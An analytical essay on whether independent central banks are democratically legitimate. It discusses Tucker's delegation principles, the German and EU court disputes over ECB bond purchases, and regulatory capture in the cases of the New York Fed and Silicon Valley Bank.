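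The political theorist Leah Downey argues in *Our Money* that delegation stays democratic over time only if the legislature keeps revisiting it and regularly shows that it can change the terms. This condition could support independence in Britain, where the chancellor restates the Bank of England's target every year, but it offers less support in the United States, where Congress last rewrote the Fed's goals in 1977. Downey uses it to argue against independence. Pino replies in *Should Politicians Control the Money Supply?* that she never shows that more political control would be desirable, and that every developed country has moved away from it. That trend is evidence that governments find independence useful, though perhaps for avoiding blame.

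### Who gains and who loses

The second premise is hard to deny. After the Brexit referendum in 2016 the pound fell, and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target but chose to accept this. Its governor, Mark Carney, argued that preventing the overshoot would have put 250,000 more people out of work. Van 't Klooster also cites an estimate by Christina and David Romer that raising the Fed's rate by one percentage point reduces industrial production by 4.3% over two years and eventually leaves prices 6% lower than they would have been. Other economists have questioned whether the effects are that large.

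Changes in interest rates also move money directly between people. If rates rise by one percentage point, a household with a £200,000 variable-rate mortgage pays £2,000 more a year in interest, while one with £50,000 in savings earns up to £500 more. The larger effects come through jobs. Olivier Coibion and three colleagues found in 2017 that tighter monetary policy in the United States increased inequality in earnings, income and consumption.

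Asset purchases loosen monetary policy, so they help people who would otherwise lose their jobs, but they also raise the prices of bonds, shares and houses. The Bank of England estimated in 2012 that the richest 5% of British households held 40% of financial assets outside pension funds. Three of its economists, Philip Bunn, Alice Pugh and Chris Yeates, later found that the loosening between 2008 and 2014 had little effect on standard measures of inequality, because most households gained by broadly similar percentages.

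If a policy adds 10% to everyone's wealth, a household with £20,000 gains £2,000 and one with £2 million gains £200,000. The richer household is still a hundred times as wealthy, but the gap between them has grown by £198,000. Economists cannot settle whether the ratio or the gap matters more.

The philosophers and political scientists Dietsch, Claveau and Fontan argue in *Do central banks serve the people?* (2018) that unconventional policies have significantly worsened inequality and that central banks have become worryingly dependent on financial markets. Central banks have responded with studies defending their asset purchases. In *More equal compared to what?*, published on Justice Everywhere, the three accuse central banks of evading the issue. They argue that it is not enough for asset purchases to be better than doing nothing if a fairer policy was available, just as airlines that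 could develop emission-free technology would have no excuse for failing to perfect it.

That is a reasonable standard, but it creates a difficulty for the critics. Sending newly created money to every citizen would be one fairer option, but it looks so much like public spending that it would give unelected officials a more political job than they have now.

Central banks usually answer that distributive side effects fall outside their mandate (Dietsch, Fontan and Claveau, 2016, *Central Banking and Inequality*) or that their tools are too blunt to help particular groups. But Fontan, Dietsch and colleagues (2022) point out in *Central banking and inequalities* that the Fed and the Bank of Canada did target particular sectors during the pandemic. The European Central Bank's purchases of company bonds were even more selective. They included debt from the budget airline Ryanair, the luxury group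 LVMH and an Austrian gambling company, but none from sustainable energy companies.

A stronger defence is that elected governments can still tax the gains and compensate the losers. They often do not, and in those cases they share responsibility for the result.

Defenders also say that central bankers only pursue a goal the public already holds, and most people do want low inflation. Joseph Stiglitz objects in *Too important for bankers* that controlling inflation is only a means to faster, steadier growth and lower unemployment. Even people who agree on a target can disagree about the job losses involved in meeting it, so it matters who sits on the committee.

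Van 't Klooster cites data on the boards of 20 central banks in developed countries from 1950 to 2000. Of the members, 95% were men and 47% had never worked outside finance or bureaucracy. Members from finance preferred higher interest rates than those from government. In his lecture *Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (1998), Stiglitz calls for decision-makers to be chosen more democratically and for a more representative governance structure. Governments could do much of this through appointments, without giving ministers control of interest rates.

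### Tucker's principles

If central bankers do make value-laden choices, defenders of their independence need to say which choices central bankers may make. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tries to do this in his book *Unelected Power*, starting from what happens when policy fails. Voters can throw out a bad government and still trust the system, but they cannot throw out a bad central banker. In a lecture on the book, also titled *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) argued that failures by unelected officials can therefore slowly erode trust in government itself.

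He does not think expertise justifies independence, since experts can publish their advice and let a minister decide. A legislature should delegate only where four main conditions hold:

- The public has a settled goal.
- The legislature can state an objective that outsiders can monitor.
- Elected politicians could not credibly commit to the policy themselves.
- The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values.

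Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his full list, which also requires tools that experts confidently expect to work and a legislature able to oversee the agency. The table applies the four main conditions to three central bank tools.

| Condition | Setting interest rates | Buying assets | Emergency lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled goal | Mostly. People want low inflation but disagree about its cost in jobs. | The same, if the purchases serve the inflation target. | Partly. People want to avoid panics but resent rescues. |
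| Measurable standard | Yes, where there is a numerical target. | Weak. Nobody agrees on how much buying is enough. | Only if the law says who may borrow and on what terms. |
| Commitment problem | Yes. | Yes. A government could buy its own debt to avoid raising taxes. | Yes. A promise not to rescue bankrupt firms is hard to keep. |
| No big distributive choices | Debatable. | Doubtful for government bonds, and worse for company bonds. | Only if the borrowers are solvent. |

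The last condition causes the most trouble. Dietsch (2019), in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy*, argues that monetary policy now has such large distributive effects that enforcing the condition would require ending central bank independence. He thinks that would be as undesirable as leaving the effects unchecked, and proposes looking for other ways to manage the conflict. Tucker can reply that the legislature makes the big choice when it sets and ranks the objectives, and the central bank only carries it out. This reply works fairly well for the Bank of England, but the Fed has to weigh employment against price stability itself.

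Tucker would keep asset purchases as small as possible and have the central bank choose any private securities by formula, from as many sectors as it can. A formula prevents favouritism towards a particular firm, but the purchases still help companies large enough to issue bonds more than they help small businesses.

Emergency lending to an insolvent bank can shift losses from some depositors to others. Suppose a bank owes depositors £100 million and its assets are worth only £90 million. If it closed today, each depositor would recover 90%. If the central bank instead lends it £40 million, taking £40 million of its best assets as collateral, the first depositors to run can withdraw that £40 million in full. The remaining £50 million of assets must then cover £60 million of deposits, so everyone else recovers 83%. The central bank gets its money back and taxpayers lose nothing, but the loan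 has moved £4 million from slower depositors to faster ones. If the bank had been solvent, with assets worth £110 million, everyone could have been paid in full.

Tucker therefore wants central banks to lend only to sound firms, against good collateral. This rule reduces the distributive choices but doesn't remove them, because in a panic it can be very hard to tell whether a firm is sound. He also says officials should consult elected politicians before using their legal powers in ways legislators never contemplated, and that the ECB should have done so.

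Larry Summers questioned the third condition in a 2017 exchange with Tucker. He argued that the time-inconsistency case lost its force when inflation was too low, and that new tools had made monetary policy more political. Tucker answered that politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus needed after 2008, because low rates anger savers, who vote in large numbers. High inflation has since returned, which weakens Summers's point about time inconsistency but not his point about the new tools.

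Tucker's constitutional argument for central bank independence holds at any level of inflation. Unexpected inflation works like a tax on anyone who holds money or government debt, so a president who controlled the central bank could raise revenue without the legislature's consent. Independence therefore protects the legislature's power to tax. This is a good reason to keep monetary policy away from the executive, but a weaker reason to keep it from the legislature itself. Tucker mentions the option of giving it to a committee of Congress but passes over it.

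### Why not taxes too?

While defending the Fed's independence, Alan Blinder kept noticing that his arguments applied to many other areas of policy. Like monetary policy, tax policy is technical, its effects take years to appear, and its drawbacks often come before its benefits. In 1997 he asked why Congress should delegate monetary policy but keep control of tax policy.

He sketched an independent tax authority, without necessarily advocating it. Congress would decide whether to tax income or consumption, which activities to encourage and how much to redistribute. Presidential appointees with fixed terms and a staff of experts would work out the details. They could either have limited powers to decide for themselves or submit a complete package for Congress to accept or reject. Alesina and Tabellini mention a similar proposal from the Business Council of Australia in 1999.

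The usual reply to Blinder is that taxes redistribute, and The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* argues that the public does not want independent agencies to make big distributional choices. But Blinder leaves the distributive goals to Congress, and interest rates redistribute too. Taxes and interest rates differ only in how much they redistribute and how easily people can identify the losers. Farmers know they will lose if their tax break ends, but nobody knows in advance which workers will lose their jobs when rates rise. This makes independence politically easier to sustain for monetary policy than for tax policy, but hardly fairer.

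A better reply is that tax policy has no equivalent of the 2% inflation target, so an authority told to make taxes simple, efficient and fair could defend almost any tax code it wrote. Blinder himself concedes that evidence on policy is rarely conclusive and that technocrats have ideologies too.

According to *Unheard Nerds*, a review of a later book of his, Blinder thinks technocrats should handle issues that involve "the apportionment of pain", but not those where value judgments are central. These tests conflict, since deciding who suffers is a value judgment. His own example of military base closures suggests a way to resolve the conflict. When Congress could not agree on which bases to close, it had a commission draw up a list and then voted on the whole list. Elected politicians still made the final decision, so this approach delegates much less power than central bank independence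 does and is easier to justify.

### Does anyone pay for failure?

GIS Reports' *The myths of central bank independence*, a free-market critique, claims that independent central bankers are unaccountable because they face no meaningful sanctions when they miss their mandates. The inflation of 2021–22 is a test of this claim. In May 2022, when US consumer prices were more than 8% higher than a year earlier, the Senate confirmed Jerome Powell for a second term as Fed chair by 80 votes to 19. Andrew Bailey stayed on as governor of the Bank of England after inflation passed 11%. Australia came closest to imposing a penalty when its government declined in 2023 to extend Philip Lowe's term as central bank governor, although he served the full seven years.

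The charge is therefore mostly true of individuals, but punishing every miss would be a mistake. Suppose half of governors are competent, and inflation rises above 5% during the terms of 20% of the competent ones and 40% of the others. If inflation passes 5%, the chance that the governor is incompetent is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two-thirds, so a third of automatic dismissals would remove a competent governor. Comparing inflation with that of countries hit by the same shock would help distinguish competent governors from incompetent ones, as would checking whether the bank's reasoning made sense when it decided.

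Politicians suffered more for the inflation than Fed officials did. The Democrats lost the US presidency in 2024 after many voters complained about prices. Their spending had probably contributed to the inflation, but they could not have ordered the Fed to raise rates sooner. Voters who wanted to punish the Fed could only vote against politicians, because Fed officials are not elected.

Refusing to reappoint a governor is a mild sanction that does not interrupt a term, but the ECB's single terms rule it out. A legislature can also narrow a central bank's powers or formally criticise it. According to The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), Tucker thinks elected politicians who believe an agency is failing its mandate should have to object publicly and explicitly. This would at least stop them from complaining about inflation while quietly leaving the people responsible in place.

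### Critics on the left and right

Critics on the left often argue that independence helps governments avoid responsibility. Fazi's *The myth of central bank independence* calls it a useful fiction that lets politicians blame a central bank for high interest rates they privately support. He thinks the ECB is the only major central bank that is truly independent, and that its record shows why no others should be. If he is right about the other banks, their governments already have the power to direct monetary policy, and the problem for voters is that ministers will not admit it. Giving ministers more power would not fix that, but making them say publicly whether they accept the bank's decisions might.

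Critics on the right more often want to limit what central banks can do. *Central Bank Independence — To What Degree?* calls for legal limits on how many reserves the Fed may create or how far it may move interest rates. The Fed could exceed these limits temporarily in an emergency but would need approval from Congress to keep doing so. The essay notes that between 2005 and 2025 the Fed's securities holdings grew from about $800 billion to $6.4 trillion, while share prices rose about 5.5-fold and consumer prices only 1.7-fold. Company profits grew too, so these figures cannot show how much of the rise in share prices the Fed caused. The proposal is sensible for asset purchases, because the Fed could act in a crisis and Congress could vote later. Fixed limits on interest rates would be riskier, because an unusually large shock might require an unusually high rate for years.

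Ferret Mas's *Distributive Justice, Political Legitimacy, and Independent Central Banks* (2024) treats independence as a matter of degree, whereas both camps tend to argue as though a central bank must be either independent or not. Degrees of independence suit central banks because their tools differ. A legislature could leave interest rates to the central bank, cap its asset purchases and require a minister to approve unusual loans. In the United States, the Fed has needed the Treasury secretary's approval since 2010 for emergency lending beyond its ordinary loans to banks.

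## The European Central Bank and independence fixed by treaty

The EU treaties protect the European Central Bank's independence, and amending them takes the agreement of all 27 member states, including the six that do not use the euro. No single parliament can therefore change the law to adjust the ECB's freedom tool by tool. Lawyers call a rule entrenched when an ordinary legislative majority cannot change it.

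Congress could end the Fed's independence next year, so its decision not to is some evidence that elected politicians still consent to it. The survival of the ECB's mandate is much weaker evidence of consent, because changing it requires all 27 EU governments to agree. If each government independently had a 95% chance of backing a particular change, the chance that all of them would back it would be about 25% (0.95²⁷). Real governments influence one another, so the figure is only illustrative.

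### What the treaties fix

Four articles of the European Union's main working treaty matter most.

- Article 127, besides ranking price stability first, leaves the ECB and the national central banks to define and carry out monetary policy.
- Article 130, besides banning instructions, commits governments not to try to influence the central banks' decision-makers.
- Article 282 gives the ECB control of its own finances and the sole right to authorise the issue of euros.
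- Article 123 bars central banks from lending to governments or buying bonds directly from them.

The last of these lets central banks buy government bonds from investors who already own them. The drafters deliberately allowed this, according to *The ECB, the courts and the issue of democratic legitimacy after Weiss* (de Boer and van 't Klooster, 2020).

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can amend the list of monetary policy tools in the ECB's statute without a new treaty. The Council can also define more precisely what the ban on financing governments covers, as it did in 1993. The goal of price stability and the ECB's freedom from instructions are much harder to change than the tools.

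### The promise to buy bonds

A euro-area government cannot create money to repay its debts, so fear of a default can help cause one. A government that owes 120% of national income at 3% interest pays 3.6% of national income a year in interest. If frightened investors demand 7%, its annual interest bill rises towards 8.4% of national income as it replaces old debt with new, and default becomes more likely.

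In July 2012, with Spain and Italy in this position, the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. That September the ECB announced Outright Monetary Transactions, a programme to buy unlimited amounts of a troubled government's bonds from investors if the government accepted reforms agreed with the euro area's rescue fund. Many economists credit the announcement with ending the crisis. The ECB had still not used the programme when Hinarejos analysed the court case about it in *Gauweiler and the Outright Monetary Transactions Programme*.

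More than 35,000 people, including the politician Peter Gauweiler, challenged the programme in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. They relied on the court's 1993 argument about the treaty that created the euro. The court had accepted the ECB's independence as an exception to democratic control, partly because Germany's own independent central bank had protected the currency well. But the German parliament had consented only to the powers in the treaty. If the ECB exceeded them, it would be acting *ultra vires*, or outside its legal powers, without authorisation from anyone Germans had elected. Holding the bank to its mandate matters more when voters can't easily change that mandate.

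The German judges doubted that the programme was legal and asked the European Court of Justice to rule on it. The ECB had argued that panic in some bond markets prevented its interest rates from working across the whole euro area. In its Gauweiler judgment, the court upheld the programme as monetary policy and said the ECB needed "broad discretion" over technical choices (European Court of Justice, 2015).

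The court also found no breach of the ban on financing governments, provided investors could not count on reselling their bonds to the ECB. A bank that could count on this could buy bonds from a government one day and sell them to the ECB the next, which would amount to an ECB loan to the government. The German court accepted the ruling in 2016.

### Two courts on the same programme

In March 2015 the ECB began a much larger programme. Inflation was too low and interest rates were already near zero, so the ECB and the national central banks bought government bonds across the euro area to bring down longer-term borrowing costs. By November 2019 they had bought about €2.1 trillion of public debt. Another group of Germans, including the industrialist Heinrich Weiss, sued, and the German court again asked the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg for a ruling.

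The EU court upheld this programme too. *The ECB's PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (2018), the court's summary of its Weiss judgment, explains that a central bank cannot influence inflation without affecting the rest of the economy. Such effects do not by themselves turn monetary policy into economic policy, which the treaties leave mainly to national governments. The judges looked for "manifest" errors in the ECB's reasoning and found none. Limits on how much of each bond the central banks could buy helped the programme comply with the ban on financing governments. Van der Sluis (2019) argued that the ruling showed the court was again unwilling to review the ECB strictly.

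On 5 May 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to follow the EU court's ruling on the ECB's bond purchases. The vote was 7 to 1, according to Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020). In *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the German court called the EU court's review of proportionality "not comprehensible" and held that both the EU court and the ECB had acted outside their powers.

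Proportionality means that a measure's burdens should not be excessive compared with its benefits. Suppose a programme raises inflation by 0.1 percentage points but also cuts the interest rate on €2 trillion of government borrowing by one percentage point, saving governments €20 billion a year. The EU court would ask whether the aim was price stability, whether the law allowed the tool and whether a smaller programme would clearly have worked as well. The programme could pass all three tests, but the German court would also ask whether the small increase in inflation justified the large effect on public budgets.

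The German judges listed other side effects, including losses for savers, help for banks that could offload risky bonds, and the survival of companies that would otherwise fail. They found that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed these effects against the benefits, but they did not find that the effects outweighed the benefits. They also accepted, with misgivings, that the programme did not breach the ban on financing governments. But they ordered Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB explained why the effects were proportionate.

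Asking the ECB for an explanation is reasonable, but the German court made its case badly. De Boer and van 't Klooster point out that ECB officials had discussed side effects in public for years. Isabel Schnabel, a member of its Executive Board, had done so three months before the ruling in Karlsruhe, where the court sits. The judges gave much attention to German savers and little to people who kept their jobs because of the programme. The experts they heard were mainly conservative German economists and representatives of the financial industry. It was also a national court judging a policy that covered nineteen countries.

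### How the dispute ended

The ECB weighed the programme's benefits and drawbacks at its meeting on 3 and 4 June 2020 and concluded that the benefits were greater. On 26 June the Bundesbank passed the relevant documents, some of them classified, to the German finance ministry, which forwarded them to parliament. On 2 July the Bundestag, the elected chamber, declared that the ECB had met the court's requirements, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds.

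Some of the complainants asked the court to enforce its judgment more strictly. The court dismissed their applications in April 2021 (*Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution*, 2021). It found that the government and the Bundestag had done enough, but did not decide whether the ECB's assessment fully satisfied the law.

The European Commission, which enforces EU law, opened a case against Germany in June 2021 and closed it that December after Germany formally accepted that the EU court's decisions are final and promised to use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent a repeat. Giegerich (2021), in *All's well that ends well*, welcomed the outcome but noted that those means are limited. A government cannot tell its constitutional court how to rule, and EU law itself requires national courts to be independent.

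Both courts still claim final authority to decide whether the ECB has exceeded its powers. In December 2025 the EU court strengthened its position by ruling that Poland had broken EU law when its Constitutional Tribunal rejected the EU court's authority. But the EU court cannot annul a national court's judgment, so another German ruling against the ECB remains possible. If the Bundesbank had to withdraw from a large programme, the euro area's biggest economy would be outside part of the common monetary policy.

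### Choices that nobody authorised

De Boer and van 't Klooster argue that neither court could have made the ECB's decisions democratic. They find "authorization gaps" in the mandate, where officials must make a major choice with almost no guidance from the treaty.

| Problem | What the ECB did | What it could also have done |
|---|---|---|
| Panic in a government's bond market | Promised to buy bonds | Left prices to investors |
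| Low inflation with interest rates near zero | Bought bonds on a large scale | Accepted lower inflation |
| Climate effects of buying company bonds | Bought in proportion to the market, which favoured carbon-intensive firms | Favoured greener firms |

The EU court left these choices to the ECB, while the German court claimed a role in them. Judges are no more answerable to voters than central bankers, and they know less about monetary policy. De Boer and van 't Klooster therefore want elected politicians to give the ECB more guidance. They suggest a regular statement of its goals, as in Britain, and fuller use of existing powers to define its tools. They add that this need not encourage short-term thinking, because European countries hold elections at different times and many of them must agree before anything changes.

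Guidance is also hard to produce because it needs so much agreement, and governments may prefer to say nothing anyway. Many quietly supported the ECB's bond purchases without having to defend them to voters. De Boer and van 't Klooster rightly say that such informal support is not authorisation, because it gives voters no clear decision to hold anyone responsible for. Their proposal must also comply with Article 130, which bans instructions to the ECB. Politicians could define which bonds the ECB may buy, but an order to buy Italian bonds next month would breach the ban.

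The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf was more pessimistic. He distinguished between legitimacy from citizens' participation and legitimacy from good results, and argued in 2011 that the euro had damaged both. If the ECB sets its rate at 3% when inflation is 1% in Germany and 4% in Spain, borrowing costs 2% after inflation in Germany and −1% in Spain, so credit is cheaper in the country that is already overheating. Spain can no longer raise its own interest rate or, if the boom ends in a debt crisis, devalue its currency. Clearer guidance for the ECB would not solve this, though governments can restrain a boom with taxes or stricter rules on lending.

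Before the euro, smaller countries that tied their currencies to Germany's had to follow the Bundesbank, where they had no vote. In 1992 the Bundesbank raised interest rates to contain inflation after German reunification, and much of the EU went into recession. At the ECB, the central bank governors of Malta and Germany each have one vote when their turn comes. Because every member state must agree to change the treaty, Malta can also stop large countries from changing the ECB's goal or voting rules to suit themselves.

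Entrenchment also makes a commitment to low inflation more credible. Someone who lends to a government for ten years wants to know that a new parliament will not abandon low inflation after five. Rogoff's critics objected that a government could take independence away, but that is much harder when any of 26 other governments can veto the change. Credibility is a good reason to entrench the goal and the ban on instructions, but a weaker reason to let officials decide how far their tools extend. The veto protects small countries from changes to the rules, but not from decisions the ECB makes under them.

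### Questions without a penalty

The European Parliament is the elected body that questions the ECB most regularly. The bank's president appears before its economic affairs committee about four times a year, in hearings known as the monetary dialogue. Parliament can publish a critical resolution, but it cannot dismiss the president, cut the bank's budget, change the mandate or veto appointments. In 2012 it voted against Yves Mersch, partly because his appointment would leave the Executive Board without a woman, but EU leaders appointed him anyway.

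The hearings have some substance, since the study by Fraccaroli and colleagues suggests that members ask about the bank's objectives. But members may not get useful answers, because each has only a few minutes and the ECB tends to defend a decision by explaining how it serves price stability. That explanation may be true and still not show why the bank chose one remedy over another.

The Bundestag obtained classified documents less than eight weeks after the 2020 judgment because the ECB risked losing the Bundesbank from its programme. The European Parliament has no comparable leverage. This is a single case, and the threat came from a court whose authority to make it was doubtful, but it suggests that more hearings would achieve less than giving Parliament some power to act on the answers. One option would be to require Parliament's approval before the ECB could extend an emergency programme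 beyond a year, though that would probably require a treaty change.

### Conditions on governments

During the euro crisis the ECB also told governments what to do. In November 2010 its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, wrote to Ireland's finance minister that emergency lending to Irish banks would continue only if Ireland asked for a rescue and committed to spending cuts and reforms. In August 2011 Trichet and Draghi, who then ran Italy's central bank, sent the Italian government detailed demands for economic reform. The ECB began buying Italian bonds days later. The treaty barred Italy's government from instructing the ECB, but no equally clear rule stopped the ECB from using its power over bond markets to press the government.

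Greece is a harder case. In June 2015 its government called a referendum on its creditors' terms, and frightened savers withdrew their money. The ECB refused to raise its limit on emergency lending to Greek banks. The banks closed for three weeks, and the vote took place in the first week. Most customers could withdraw only €60 a day. Greek voters could reasonably see this as pressure. But central banks should not lend to insolvent banks, and the solvency of Greek banks depended on the government's, which depended on a deal with its creditors. Whether the ECB lent more or refused, it would strengthen either the government or the creditors in their negotiations.

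The bond-buying promise of 2012 was an improvement because euro-area finance ministers, who answer to their own parliaments, had to approve the conditions. The Transmission Protection Instrument, which the ECB created in July 2022, gives much of that decision back to the bank. It lets the ECB buy a country's bonds when the bank considers a rise in their yields "unwarranted". The ECB checks whether the government follows EU budget rules, has sustainable debt and avoids severe economic imbalances, but the country does not need a rescue programme. The ECB did not use the instrument in the first three years after creating it.

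Suppose French voters elect a government that plans to borrow heavily, and its borrowing costs rise by two percentage points. Some of the rise may reflect a real risk of default and the rest panic, but no statistic can reliably separate the two. If the ECB buys French bonds, it makes the government's plans cheaper, and if it refuses, it may force the government to abandon them. Either choice affects French politics. The European Parliament and the Council could use their power over the ECB's statute to set conditions for such purchases before a case like this arises, so that elected politicians would at least have written the rules.

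## Capture of bank supervisors by banks

Capture occurs when a regulator's decisions are steered away from the public interest and towards the interest of the industry it regulates. The EU treaty stops governments from instructing the European Central Bank, but banks can influence their supervisors without giving instructions, because they supply most of the information examiners use and can offer examiners better-paid jobs.

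Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture too readily. To prove it, they say, one must:

- state what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

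Evidence that banks gained from a decision, or had a motive to seek it, is therefore not enough to prove capture. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding, and Carpenter and Moss admit that even their best American example, the board that once regulated airlines, may not meet it. The standard is right for accusing an agency of capture, but a legislature designing an agency has to guard against capture before anyone can prove it.

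If examiners notice that a bank holds too many long-term bonds and their agency does nothing, capture is one of several possible explanations, and each requires a different remedy.

| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The bank courted or threatened officials, who then treated it more gently than similar banks | Distance from the industry |
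| Honest agreement | Economists with nothing to gain also thought the bonds were safe | Staff who hold different views |
| Lack of resources | Examiners missed problems at all kinds of banks | More staff, or better-trained ones |
| Political instruction | Decisions changed after a new government appointed new leaders | Protection from politicians |

The explanations can overlap, for instance if banks persuade a government to cut the supervisor's budget.

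### How banks influence supervisors

Lobbying works partly because banks care more about a rule than anyone else does. If a looser rule saves ten banks $50 million each and costs 100 million households $10 each, the public loses $1 billion and the banks gain $500 million. Each bank will pay lawyers to argue for the change, but few households will take the time to oppose it. Banks can also threaten to sue or to complain to legislators.

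The prospect of a future job gives examiners a reason to please the banks they examine, though it may also give them a reason to look competent and tough.

Examiners who rely on a bank's own information can be misled even if they aren't hoping for a job at a bank or trying to avoid conflict. Silicon Valley Bank had broken its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure. In April 2022 the bank changed its model's assumption about how long depositors would leave their money, which lowered the reported risk even though the bank had not sold any bonds.

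Examiners who spend years among bankers may also come to share their outlook. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss would call it capture only if banks deliberately shaped that outlook for their own benefit, which is very hard to show.

Independence from politicians does not address any of this. A president who cannot dismiss a governor has less influence over the Fed, but a bank can still hire that governor later. Long terms in office and secure budgets do not give examiners a second source of data or change whom they talk to all day. Independence does stop banks from lobbying a minister to put pressure on the supervisor. But it also weakens legislative oversight, since a legislature that cannot easily intervene may be slow to notice when an agency stops enforcing the law.

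### The New York Fed

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He had free access to staff on condition that his findings stayed secret, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). Examiners told him they were afraid to contradict their bosses and layers of review watered down their findings. He reported that a number of people thought supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks", according to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014). One supervisor said that within three weeks of starting the job he had seen capture set in.

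Beim's interviews are good evidence of a timid culture, but they show little about what the banks did to create it. An internal review that the Federal Reserve (2010) completed the following year points to a lack of resources. It found that the New York Fed had managed the crisis by putting off important parts of its supervision of individual banks. A lack of resources may explain lapses in 2008 and 2009, but not the warnings that supervisors missed before the crisis.

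Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and lost her job seven months later. She had concluded that Goldman lacked a proper conflict-of-interest policy and said her superiors pressed her to change that finding. CU Times' *N.Y. Fed Report Stirs Corporate CU Failures* (2014) reports her claim that the Fed fired her for following Beim's recommendations. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whether the Fed had been too soft.

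Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. In one recording, her boss calls a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander legal but shady, yet his team raised it with Goldman only mildly. The New York Fed strongly denied that the recordings showed its culture was unchanged. The recordings are better evidence than interviews about the past because they preserve what officials said at the time. But they come from one examiner at one bank, and supervisors have limited grounds for stopping a legal deal. They are stronger evidence that supervisors deferred to Goldman than that Goldman had captured them.

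### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $211 billion. The bank took large, mostly uninsured deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew over $40 billion, and managers expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

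The Federal Reserve (2023) published an unusually frank review seven weeks later. The table draws on its main chapter, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

| Date | What supervisors saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to May 2021 | Repeated weaknesses in risk management | Rated management satisfactory and liquidity strong |
| 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations | The bank breaking its own limits on interest rate risk | Issued no formal finding |
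| November 2021 | Basic flaws in its plans for a run on deposits | Issued six findings, but put off a downgrade to gather more evidence |
| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk programme and internal audit | Demanded immediate attention to all three |
| August 2022 | The same weaknesses | Downgraded management and planned an enforcement agreement, still a draft when the bank failed |
| November 2022 | Interest income falling when the bank's model predicted a rise | Issued a first finding on interest rate risk and planned a downgrade, but did not complete it in time |

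Supervisors had several reasons for holding back. The bank was profitable, and a new team did not want to overturn a rating that colleagues had issued only months earlier. A single examiner had two or three weeks to cover interest rate risk, the bond portfolio and sometimes liquidity. The team postponed a full examination of interest rate risk to the third quarter of 2023. The Federal Reserve found that supervisory staff across the whole system fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while bank assets grew by 37%, so assets per supervisor rose by about 41%.

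Staff also said that leaders pressed them to reduce the burden on banks and collect more evidence before acting, though no written policy required this. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* attributes part of the delay to a less assertive approach. Michael Barr, the Biden appointee who led the review, had an interest in that conclusion because the approach came from his predecessor, Randal Quarles, a Trump appointee.

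By contrast, Jeremy Newell, a senior fellow at a lobby group for large banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had been assertive enough but about the wrong things. The 31 open findings support him. About half concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers, six concerned liquidity and one concerned interest rate risk. Both accounts can be right, since examiners may have spent too long on procedures and then waited too long once they found something serious.

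The best evidence for capture in the case of Silicon Valley Bank is the loosening of the rules. In 2015 the bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress to raise the $50 billion threshold above which banks faced stricter standards. Congress did so in 2018, and the Fed raised its own threshold for closer supervision to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of Becker's bank by at least three years. Becker also sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised his bank, until the bank failed.

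The bank sought weaker rules and got them, which meets part of Carpenter and Moss's third condition. But elected legislators from both parties voted for the change, and Carpenter and Moss think deregulation passed that way is less likely to count as capture. The Fed's decision to apply lighter rules to most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion is more open to the charge, because Congress had left that choice to the Fed. Becker's seat looks bad, but directors of regional Fed banks have no role in supervision, and the review does not show that he influenced the examiners. Thin staffing, inexperience and a slow search for consensus explain most of what happened, and political direction probably made the delay worse.

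### Do future jobs make supervisors lenient?

Comparing tough regulators with soft ones is misleading if risky banks choose soft regulators. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by using a law that makes state and federal regulators take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both therefore rate the same bank, on a schedule that doesn't depend on its health.

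Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for management, the category that leaves the most room for judgement. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. Weak local economies could explain both the leniency and the failures, but a 2013 version of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues also found that individual banks with a wider gap were more likely to get into severe trouble later.

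Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. The examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. Sparing a bank to keep credit flowing to local employers may be a mistake, but it is capture only if the banks brought it about. The summary of a 2012 draft of the study said that capture could explain some of the differences between states, but the published abstract omits this claim. State supervisors objected to the draft, and a letter from their association, CSBS (2012), shows that two of the draft's four authors then worked at regional Fed banks. That is a reason to be cautious about the study's comparison of state and federal supervisors, but not about its finding on jobs.

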